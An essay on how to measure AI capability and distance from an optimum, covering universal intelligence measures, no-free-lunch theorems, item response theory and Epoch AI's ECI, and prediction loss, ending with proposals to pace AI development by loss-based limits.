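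Another option is to drop the weights and ask only whether one agent beats another everywhere. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This test can separate good systems from bad ones on a short list of tasks, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, so there the test excludes nothing. Suppose a challenger does better than some policy in one environment. The two must act differently at some point. Another environment is identical up to that point, then gives the original policy full reward forever and the challenger none. Such environments need only finitely many internal states, so excluding more complicated ones doesn't solve the problem.

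### The no-free-lunch theorems

An older objection is to weighting all tasks equally. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems for search in the 1990s, and Wolpert proved similar results for learning. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) summarizes the search theorems as showing that all search methods that never revisit a point perform equally well across all possible problems.

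A learner sees 0, 1, 0, the first three digits of a four-digit binary sequence, and has to guess the fourth. Of the 16 possible sequences, two begin this way, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If all 16 are equally likely, either guess is right half the time, so spotting the alternating pattern doesn't help the learner.

The theorems depend on strong assumptions, including that only performance on new cases counts. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that a learner's ability to reproduce its training examples and a search method's ability to return to a good point it has already found are excluded by design. The theorems therefore don't cover the many practical search methods that revisit points.

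The assumption about weights matters more. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for a finite set of problems. All methods tie if and only if every problem is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the values within any problem always gives another problem in the set. Suppose a hill has heights 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 at five places in a row. Walking uphill is a good way to find the top. But a closed set that contains this hill must contain all 30 arrangements of its heights, and over all of them walking uphill is no better than trying places at random.

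Few sets meet this condition. For problems that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of three places, 15 of the 255 possible sets are closed, and with four places, 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint report that the proportion becomes negligible as the number of places grows, and *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* argues that important real-world problems are unlikely to form closed sets. For example, nearby settings of an engine usually give similar fuel consumption, and shuffling the results would destroy that regularity.

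Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems, which show that no method is better than any other when tasks have equal weights, don't apply to their measure because its weights are unequal. They are right, because a long alternating sequence has a short program, while most rearrangements of it do not and therefore get much less weight. But changing the reference machine can alter these weights almost at will, so the choice of machine can determine which method is better.

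### Choosing a natural machine

The usual reply is that the dogmatic machine is contrived and evaluators should choose a natural one. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists.

Alexander and colleagues suggest a more modest test for measures that allow both positive and negative rewards. An agent should score zero if it would behave the same with rewards and punishments swapped. An agent that always does nothing ignores its rewards, so under any machine that passed the test it would score zero and could not rank near the top if other agents scored well above zero. The test removes this absurd result, but many different machines could still pass.

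Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried the natural-machine reply in practice. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols and used each one as an environment. Shorter programs come up more often, which provides the weighting without the need to calculate $K$. In trials of 100,000 steps, six agents ranked in the expected order, from random play at the bottom to a practical approximation of AIXI at the top. In shorter trials, the approximation no longer ranked first because it learns slowly.

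The results were qualitatively the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols available to the programs or swapped the order of rewards and observations. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since both are small changes to a single machine. Legg and Veness call the experiment one data point and describe dependence on the machine as "perhaps the most worrying potential problem" with the measure. They expect that a machine based on Lisp, a language in which lists are easy to handle, would favour agents that are good with lists. The test also doesn't measure distance from the optimum, because AIXI cannot be run on it and nobody knows the best possible score on the sampled programs.

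### Restricting the environments or giving up the weights

The dogmatic prior relies on the threat of a punishment that never ends, so another reply is to exclude environments with irreversible mistakes. In one such class, the agent sees the full state of its environment and can always return to any earlier state. Leike and Hutter note that in this class, an agent that cares about the distant future and plans optimally from its starting weights eventually performs as well as one that knew the environment from the beginning. The guarantee puts no limit on how long this takes. It also excludes a lot of real work, because an agent that deletes a company's only copy of its records cannot undo the mistake.

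An agent that explores much more than AIXI does has a weaker guarantee that holds in all computable environments. Averaged over time, its results approach the best still possible from wherever it has ended up. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap, where every action is optimal because none makes any difference.

Alexander's 2019 proposal drops the numerical weights. Each environment counts as one vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. A lead of 10,000 points counts the same as a lead of 0.00001, much as chess ratings ignore how decisively a game was won. Alexander defends ignoring the margin by pointing out that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 gives an essentially equivalent environment.

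Simple majority voting across tasks would not work, because it can rank agents in a cycle. Suppose agents A, B and C finish in that order on the first task, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in voting theory, implies that with finitely many voters, the only rule that meets certain reasonable conditions is to let one voter decide everything.

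When infinitely many environments vote, another solution is to use a mathematical object called a free ultrafilter. It specifies which groups of environments are large enough to win, so that exactly one of any two complementary groups wins and no single environment can decide the result. This makes the rankings consistent. But mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can exhibit a specific one, and different choices can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter instead of an arbitrary choice of reference machine. As Alexander acknowledges, the approach does not work with a finite list of tasks. Even where it works, it only ranks agents and does not measure how far any of them is from the best.

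### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce skill by building in knowledge or by using practically unlimited training data. Roughly, his measure is how far a system had to generalise beyond what it had seen, divided by the prior knowledge and experience it used.

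Suppose two systems with the same prior knowledge both reach 90% on a new kind of puzzle, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. They have the same gap to the optimum on the puzzle, but the first scores far higher on Chollet's measure. A system can also have a gap of zero and score poorly on Chollet's measure, for example if it plays noughts and crosses perfectly because a programmer typed in every move.

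Chollet cites the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to define intelligence relative to a stated scope of tasks rather than all tasks, and recommends tasks and prior knowledge that suit comparison with people. The evaluator still has to choose the scope and decide how valuable each task is. The formal definition also measures knowledge and experience by program length in a fixed language, so it still depends on a reference machine. The measure can show that one system learns more efficiently than another, but not how far a system's performance is from the best possible.

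### What the negative results mean for finite sets of tasks

These theorems matter much less for the finite lists of tasks that evaluators use. An exam with 100 questions and four options for each has $4^{100}$ possible answer keys. Averaged over all of them, every set of answers scores 25%, which is a small example of the no-free-lunch result. But the exam has only one correct key, so someone who knows the material can expect to score higher than someone who guesses.

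Changing the weights also has a limited effect when the list of tasks is fixed. The overall gap is a weighted average of the system's gaps on single tasks, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If those run from 0.05 to 0.20, no choice of weights can put the system more than 0.20 from the optimum. Leike and Hutter could move AIXI from one end of the scale to the other only because the class of all computable environments contains a trap for every agent. A benchmark contains such a trap only if someone includes one. The weights can still change which of two systems has the smaller overall gap.

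The theorems do count against extending the result from the listed tasks to all tasks. A system that comes within 0.05 of the optimum on each of 1,000 tasks would still fail completely in some computable environments, and mathematics alone does not justify treating those environments as unimportant. That requires evidence that the tasks people care about resemble the listed ones. Evaluators can look for this evidence by checking whether results on some tasks predict results on others, a check that Legg and Hutter's definition never required.

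## The case for one capability scale fitted to many benchmarks

If results on some tasks predict results on others, a single number for each system might account for most of its scores. The usual way to estimate such a number is item response theory (IRT), which lets examiners compare students who took exams of different difficulty.

Its simplest form is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Each test-taker has an ability $\theta$, each question has a difficulty $b$, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

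$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ is the logistic function, used here as the link function, the assumed curve that turns ability minus difficulty into an expected score. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% with one more unit of ability and 88% with two more, and falls to 27% with one unit less.

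Each unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, on easy and hard questions alike. If Anna is one unit more able than Ben, her odds are about 2.7 times his on every question, so in principle an examiner can use any set of questions to compare them.

Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so statisticians estimate both by finding the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. The Rasch model ranks students who answered the same questions by the number they got right. Difficulty matters when students answered different questions, because six out of ten on a hard paper leads to a higher ability estimate than six out of ten on an easy one.

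Some questions also separate strong students from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model gives each question a discrimination, $a$, and the chance of a correct answer becomes $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$. With $a = 2$, a student one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance and a student one unit below has a 12% chance. With $a = 0.5$, their chances are 62% and 38%, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence of ability.

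### From questions to whole benchmarks

For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI treats each benchmark as if it were one exam question with partial credit. The equation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ does the job of discrimination. Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and have very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, the first of Chollet's puzzle benchmarks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML's slope is 0.08, so a model needs about 35 extra ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, about 13 points are enough.

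The equation can be used to compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests. Take an easy and a hard benchmark, both with a slope of 1. Model A took only the easy one and scored 73%, so its capability is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B took only the hard one and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model C took both. Its 88% on the easy benchmark puts it 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 27% on the hard one puts it 1 unit below. The hard benchmark must therefore be 3 units harder than the easy one, and B must be 2 units more capable than A. The equation also predicts the missing scores, about 12% for A on the hard benchmark and about 95% for B on the easy one.

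Real scores are noisy and the slopes are unknown, so one connecting model isn't enough. The comparison also assumes that C has the same capability on both benchmarks. Suppose C's developer had trained it specifically on the easy benchmark, and it would otherwise have scored 73% there. B's true lead over A would then be 1 unit instead of 2.

The index's main attraction is that it can outlast its benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls it "saturation-proof". Researchers can still compare weak models on old tests such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and strong models on newer tests. The models in between connect the two groups. This lets researchers follow progress over several years, which no single benchmark allows if the best systems go from near 0% to near 100% on it within months.

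A single capability scale fitted to many benchmarks works only while someone keeps writing harder tests. Epoch AI includes a model in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would therefore have no ECI score.

The index also rewards success on hard benchmarks without anyone having to decide which ones are hard. A hard benchmark is one that capable models do badly on, and capable models are those that do well on hard benchmarks. This isn't viciously circular, because the fit estimates difficulty and capability together. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, one more ECI point raises the expected score by 2 percentage points when the score is near 50%, but by less than 0.25 percentage points when it is near 97%. Easy benchmarks therefore do little to separate strong models,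 whose order depends largely on their results on hard ones.

### The evidence from the Rosetta Stone paper

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested the method behind the index using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. They left out any model with three or fewer scores.

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The researchers fixed two of these values themselves and estimated the other 253 from the scores. The fit minimised the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. It used no information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it, so the researchers can't have built in a steady rise in capability over time.

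The equation explained about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. It did better where there was more data, explaining on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. This is a good fit for such a simple equation, although the data run from very weak models to very strong ones, which almost any sensible measure would separate. Ho and colleagues don't believe that one number fully describes a model. Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

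A more demanding test is whether the capability score predicts something outside the fit. Ho and colleagues compared it with the time horizon used by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, whereas the typical single benchmark explained 62%. A one-unit increase in capability corresponded to a time horizon about 40 times as long.

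The comparison supports the index, but both measures rise with release date, so they would correlate somewhat even if they measured different things. The comparison would also be a weaker test today, because the ECI's inputs now include METR's time horizons, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

The paper's forecasting results are encouraging but modest. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To test how well this sort of trend forecasts, Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through the results available at the start of September 2024. The line slightly underestimated the following year's models. They deliberately chose an unfavourable date, just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When they added sparser data from before 2023, the forecast underestimated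 the models by more.

Their choice of benchmarks had little effect on the average trend. In 100 fits with random subsets of the benchmarks, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. They also looked for signs that developers train for the benchmarks they publicise. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that a major developer had publicised than on others. This is about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference could be due to chance.

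Epoch AI would also like to use the scale to detect sudden acceleration early. In simulated data, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. It also gave false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations where the rate had not changed, so an alarm would only be a reason to look more closely. On real data, it found that the pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024, which other researchers dispute.

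### Current values

Since the paper, the index has grown to cover 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI has also moved to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that this method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150. The table gives some of the values Epoch AI listed in summer 2026.

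| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

By late November the highest score was 173, according to *GPT-5.2*, Epoch AI's page comparing that model with its rivals. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

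A model's score can change even when the model stays the same, because Epoch AI fits all the models together and new results for one can shift the others' scores. A change of method can shift them too. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in the summer list and 155 in November. Over the same period, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 shrank from about 3 points to 1. These shifts are within the published uncertainty, but they are a reason not to give much weight to a lead of two or three points.

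The ranking of models seems more reliable than the spacing between them, but measuring distance from the optimum requires the spacing. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a similar scale to 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI prices are falling for a given quality. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination, where test questions may have leaked into training data, barely changed the ranking (0.998, where 1 means identical). But it changed the spacing enough to move the estimated fall in prices by 0.49 log points a year, against a main estimate of 0.73.

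### Why the scale has no top

To find the position of a perfect score, one can run the equation backwards. A model with an expected score of $p$ is

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

units above the benchmark's difficulty. The table applies this to a benchmark with a slope of 1 and to the two benchmarks from the earlier example.

| Expected score | Units above difficulty, slope 1 | ECI points above difficulty, ARC-AGI | ECI points above difficulty, WeirdML |
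|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 9.5 | 25 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 22 | 57 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 33 | 86 |
| 100% | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, each tenfold cut in the error rate near a perfect score adds about 2.3 units of capability, and the scale has no upper limit. If a perfect score marked the optimum, every model would be infinitely far from it, no matter how much it improved. Epoch AI writes that "there is no maximum achievable ECI".

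A different link function wouldn't give the capability scale a maximum either. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well as the S-curve. With that line, a model reaches 100% at a definite capability, but every more capable model also scores 100%, so the benchmark can't identify a maximum capability.

Because the scale has no top, the statistical method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters it as 99.9%. Taken alone, that score on ARC-AGI would place a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas 99% would place it 22 points above. A model's ECI depends on all its scores, which dampens the effect, but Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice does affect the index. The choice matters for current models because the best score on the newest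 version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard maths problems, is already 100%.

Flawed questions reintroduce a ceiling on scores. When Epoch AI knows that some of a benchmark's questions are flawed, it rescales scores so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. It puts the error rate of the first version of FrontierMath's lower tiers at 43%, which leaves a maximum of 57%. A raw score of 55% then becomes 96%, which places the model's capability 3.3 units above the benchmark's difficulty if the slope is 1. If the true error rate were 35%, the same score would become 85%, and the model would be only 1.7 units above. An error in the ceiling distorts capability estimates most for scores near the top, where the best models are.

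Even knowing the exact optimal score on a benchmark would not give the scale an upper end. If 95% were proved to be the highest possible score, the same rescaling would turn it into 100%, and the optimum would again have no finite value on the scale. Without the rescaling, different benchmarks would give different upper ends. A 95% limit would correspond to an ECI of about 159 on ARC-AGI and 182 on WeirdML.

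The zero and the unit are conventions as well. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does halving them all while doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. On their scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81 units and GPT-5 had 2.65. Epoch AI stretches that gap to 20 points:

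$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\,\frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

It would therefore be wrong to say that GPT-5, at 150, is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. On the older scale, the difference would be 46%. Ratios between gaps, however, stay the same when the units change. For example, the 23-point gap between GPT-5 and the November record is 1.15 times the 20-point gap between the two anchors. Some researchers still doubt that equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of capability.

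The Celsius scale has a conventional zero and unit too, but water has a known boiling point on it. The ECI has no equivalent.

### Headroom against a named benchmark or reference

The scale can still express headroom on a single benchmark. On the two curves above, a model with an ECI of 155 is expected to score about 88% on ARC-AGI and 68% on WeirdML, which is 12 and 32 percentage points short of 100%. It needs about 1 more ECI point to reach 90% on ARC-AGI and about 18 more to reach 90% on WeirdML. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, 18 points is more than a year of progress.

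These estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where people most want them. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of such tests, because hardly any model had yet done well on them. When every score is close to zero, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve and are consistent with many different midpoints.

The other option is to measure distance from a named reference, such as another model or a group of people. GPT-5.2 was 18 points behind the best model in November. That gap is clear, but it will change with the next release. A human group that took enough of the same benchmarks could also have a position on the scale. One newer index, which measures four abilities separately, marks several human tiers this way.

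A high ECI doesn't guarantee that a model meets a standard from outside the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The index can rank these two models above all others, but it has no threshold for "as good as an employee" unless someone adds one.

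### Models fitted to single questions

Epoch AI works with average scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question. The drawback is that MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 16,000 questions in many subjects, enters the fit as only one score per model. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count roughly twice as much, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

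Such a split would change nothing if the evaluator had results for individual questions. Those results would also help to find flawed questions. If strong models get a question wrong about as often as weak ones, its discrimination is close to zero, and an evaluator should check whether the answer key is right. The evaluator would still have to decide how much each benchmark should count, because otherwise MMLU's 16,000 questions could easily outweigh a benchmark with a few hundred.

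Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, apply the two-parameter model to single questions. For some language models, researchers can see the probability assigned to each possible answer, while for others they can see only the answer chosen. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 and one that assigns it 0.4 may both choose it, and right-or-wrong marking would score them the same. Takayama and Shimizu's method puts both kinds of result, probabilities and chosen answers, on one scale.

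In their simulations, adding models that reveal probabilities improved the estimates of the questions' difficulty and discrimination more than adding models that give only answers. But when the existing results were precise, adding noisier right-or-wrong marks with equal weight could make the estimates worse.

The small number of available models limits this approach. A school exam may have many thousands of candidates, but an evaluator may have only tens or hundreds of distinct language models. Asking the same model a question again reduces the noise in its result but doesn't add another model to the sample. Models that share a developer or training data may also make the same mistakes, in which case a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred unrelated students.

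Takayama and Shimizu use "ability" to mean performance "within a specified benchmark domain and evaluation protocol", and they warn against reading it as general intelligence or reasoning competence. Their MMLU results show why the protocol belongs in the definition. They combined data from two public leaderboards that had run the test differently, and found systematic shifts in estimated ability between the two.

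## The case for prediction loss as the yardstick

Prediction loss has a best possible value, whereas the ECI has no top because nothing in its equation marks a best possible system. Before each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over the whole text of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the total before averaging, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.91 is a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally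 likely tokens.

Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. If $p$ stands for the true probabilities of the next token and $q$ for the model's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$L(q) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

The entropy depends only on the text. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones exactly, so it is the gap to the optimum.

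Suppose that after "she drank a cup of", writers continue with "tea" 80% of the time and "coffee" 20% of the time. The table gives the loss in nats for four models.

| Model's probability for "tea" | Loss | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.500 | 0.092 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.500 | 0.429 |

The last model has the right favourite but is so overconfident that it does worse than the first, which has no favourite at all.

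The divergence also has a real unit. A compression program can use a model's probabilities to shorten a file, and each nat of loss adds about 1.44 bits to the compressed file. The first model's divergence of 0.193 nats adds about 0.28 bits per prediction compared with the ideal predictor, or 35 kilobytes over a million predictions. Half the divergence would add half as many bits, so it makes sense to say that one model is twice as far from the ideal predictor as another.

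Prediction loss easily meets the first and third of the four conditions for a meaningful distance, because an optimum exists and every gap is in the same unit. The weights are also simple, since each token in the test text counts equally, so choosing the text means choosing the task measure. The remaining condition is that someone knows the optimum.

### The unknown floor

Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and model B has a loss of 1.9. B's loss is 0.1 lower whatever the entropy of the text, which is the lowest possible average loss. If the entropy is 1.5, A is 0.5 above it and B is 0.4 above it, so B's gap is 20% smaller than A's. If the entropy is 1.8, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so B's gap is half of A's.

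Estimates of the floor go back to at least 1951, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess English text letter by letter and concluded that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. The upper figure is more than twice the lower one, which Shannon derived by assuming that people rank the possible next letters perfectly.

Modern estimates come from scaling laws, curves that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it learned from. Jared Kaplan and colleagues made these curves famous in a 2020 paper. Their formulas had no floor, so the predicted loss fell towards zero as models grew. The researchers knew this couldn't continue, and they guessed very tentatively that text has an entropy of about 1.7 nats per token, based on the point where two of their curves began to contradict each other.

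In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor, $E$:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. As both grow without limit, the last two terms approach zero, leaving only $E$. Hoffmann's team estimated $E$ at 1.69 nats per token. Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of the paper's charts, found that the published formula fitted the data poorly, and estimated $E$ at 1.82.

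The difference is large compared with the distance being estimated. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss is about 0.25 nats above the floor with the original values and about 0.16 with the corrected ones, so the correction reduces its estimated distance from the ideal predictor by more than a third.

Neither estimate is the entropy of English. $E$ is the loss at which one type of model, with one way of splitting text into tokens and one mixture of sources, would stop improving if the curve kept its shape far beyond the data. A better design might go lower. A model's loss on enough new text is an upper bound on the entropy, but nobody has a method to prove that the entropy of ordinary writing isn't far lower. Researchers were in a similar position with the Fourier transform before November 2026, when they had a good algorithm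 but no proof of how much better another could be.

The floor also depends on the text. OpenAI's models have losses below 1 nat per token on the company's own code, while the formulas above give Chinchilla a loss above 1.9 on a mixture of mostly prose. Part of that difference comes from the models and how they split text into tokens, but code is also easier to predict because it is repetitive and follows strict rules.

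Finally, entropy is the lowest loss that a predictor with unlimited computation can reach. A web page might print a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The factors add practically nothing to the entropy, because the number determines them, but a predictor that can't factor the number still has to guess them. Under any realistic limit on computing time, the lowest attainable loss is higher than the entropy by an amount that nobody knows how to calculate.

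### Pachocki's proposal

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a shared measure of progress in AI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, a measure of prediction tracks the source of new abilities, whereas a benchmark tracks one of their uses. Benchmarks also saturate, while loss can keep falling until it reaches its minimum possible value.

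OpenAI measures loss on code from its private codebase. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an OpenAI talk, quotes a speaker who calls the codebase "a very good held out" because it isn't on the internet. If it were, a model might have memorised it during training.

OpenAI has published results for 13 models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

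Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with the first transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A model with a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, but would take more than two and a half years at the earlier rate.

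Those forecasts use positions on the scale, so they don't require knowing the floor. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki names the unknown floor as one of four problems with the measure. Using his figures, as the loss of OpenAI's models fell from 0.91 to 0.76, they closed 48% of the gap if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, but only 25% if it is 0.3.

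Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggests that one condition could be inventing a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, where they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman back perplexity as the measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first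 limit should be or who would enforce it.

Setting a limit relative to people requires knowing where people fall on the scale, and loss doesn't provide a useful human position. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token of web text and found that they did worse than even small language models. GPT-3 would already have exceeded a limit based on how well people predict, although it was much less capable than an educated adult at most work. The comparison with IQ is also loose, because a loss of 0.76 has no fixed relation to human ability. The first limit would have to come from other evidence about what models can do, and Altman and Brockman want it to depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

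### How closely capability follows loss

Prediction and capability are linked. In 2024 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested about 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics, and measured how well each model compressed new text from the matching area. Average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as compression improved, with a correlation of about 0.95, even though the models came from different developers and varied greatly in size.

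Averages hide differences between tasks, though. In the same year, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models perform no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain level, and then improve quickly. On such a task, all of the improvement might come in the second half of a steady fall in loss.

Two models can have the same loss on a multiple-choice question but differ in accuracy. If both give the right answer a probability of 0.4, the question adds 0.92 nats to each model's loss. The first model divides the remaining 0.6 equally among three wrong answers, so it chooses the right one. The second gives 0.5 to one wrong answer and chooses that instead.

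In a longer task, a single token may decide the result. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token proof introduces the key idea. Model A gives that token a probability of 0.01 and model B gives it 0.5. If they predict everything else equally well, B produces the idea 50 times as often, but its loss on the proof is lower by only $\ln(50)/1000$, or about 0.004 nats per token.

OpenAI's trend includes a long period in which capability rose while loss changed little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On Epoch AI's summer list, GPT-5.2 was 27 points above GPT-4, a larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

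### Kaplan's reply

Most of that improvement came after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming and gets rewards for success. OpenAI measures loss before this stage begins.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss curve and a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises loss as a research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

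First, prediction loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese report on the reply, gives his figures, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, which is related to the ECI. The table shows four OpenAI models on the same index.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index |
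|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
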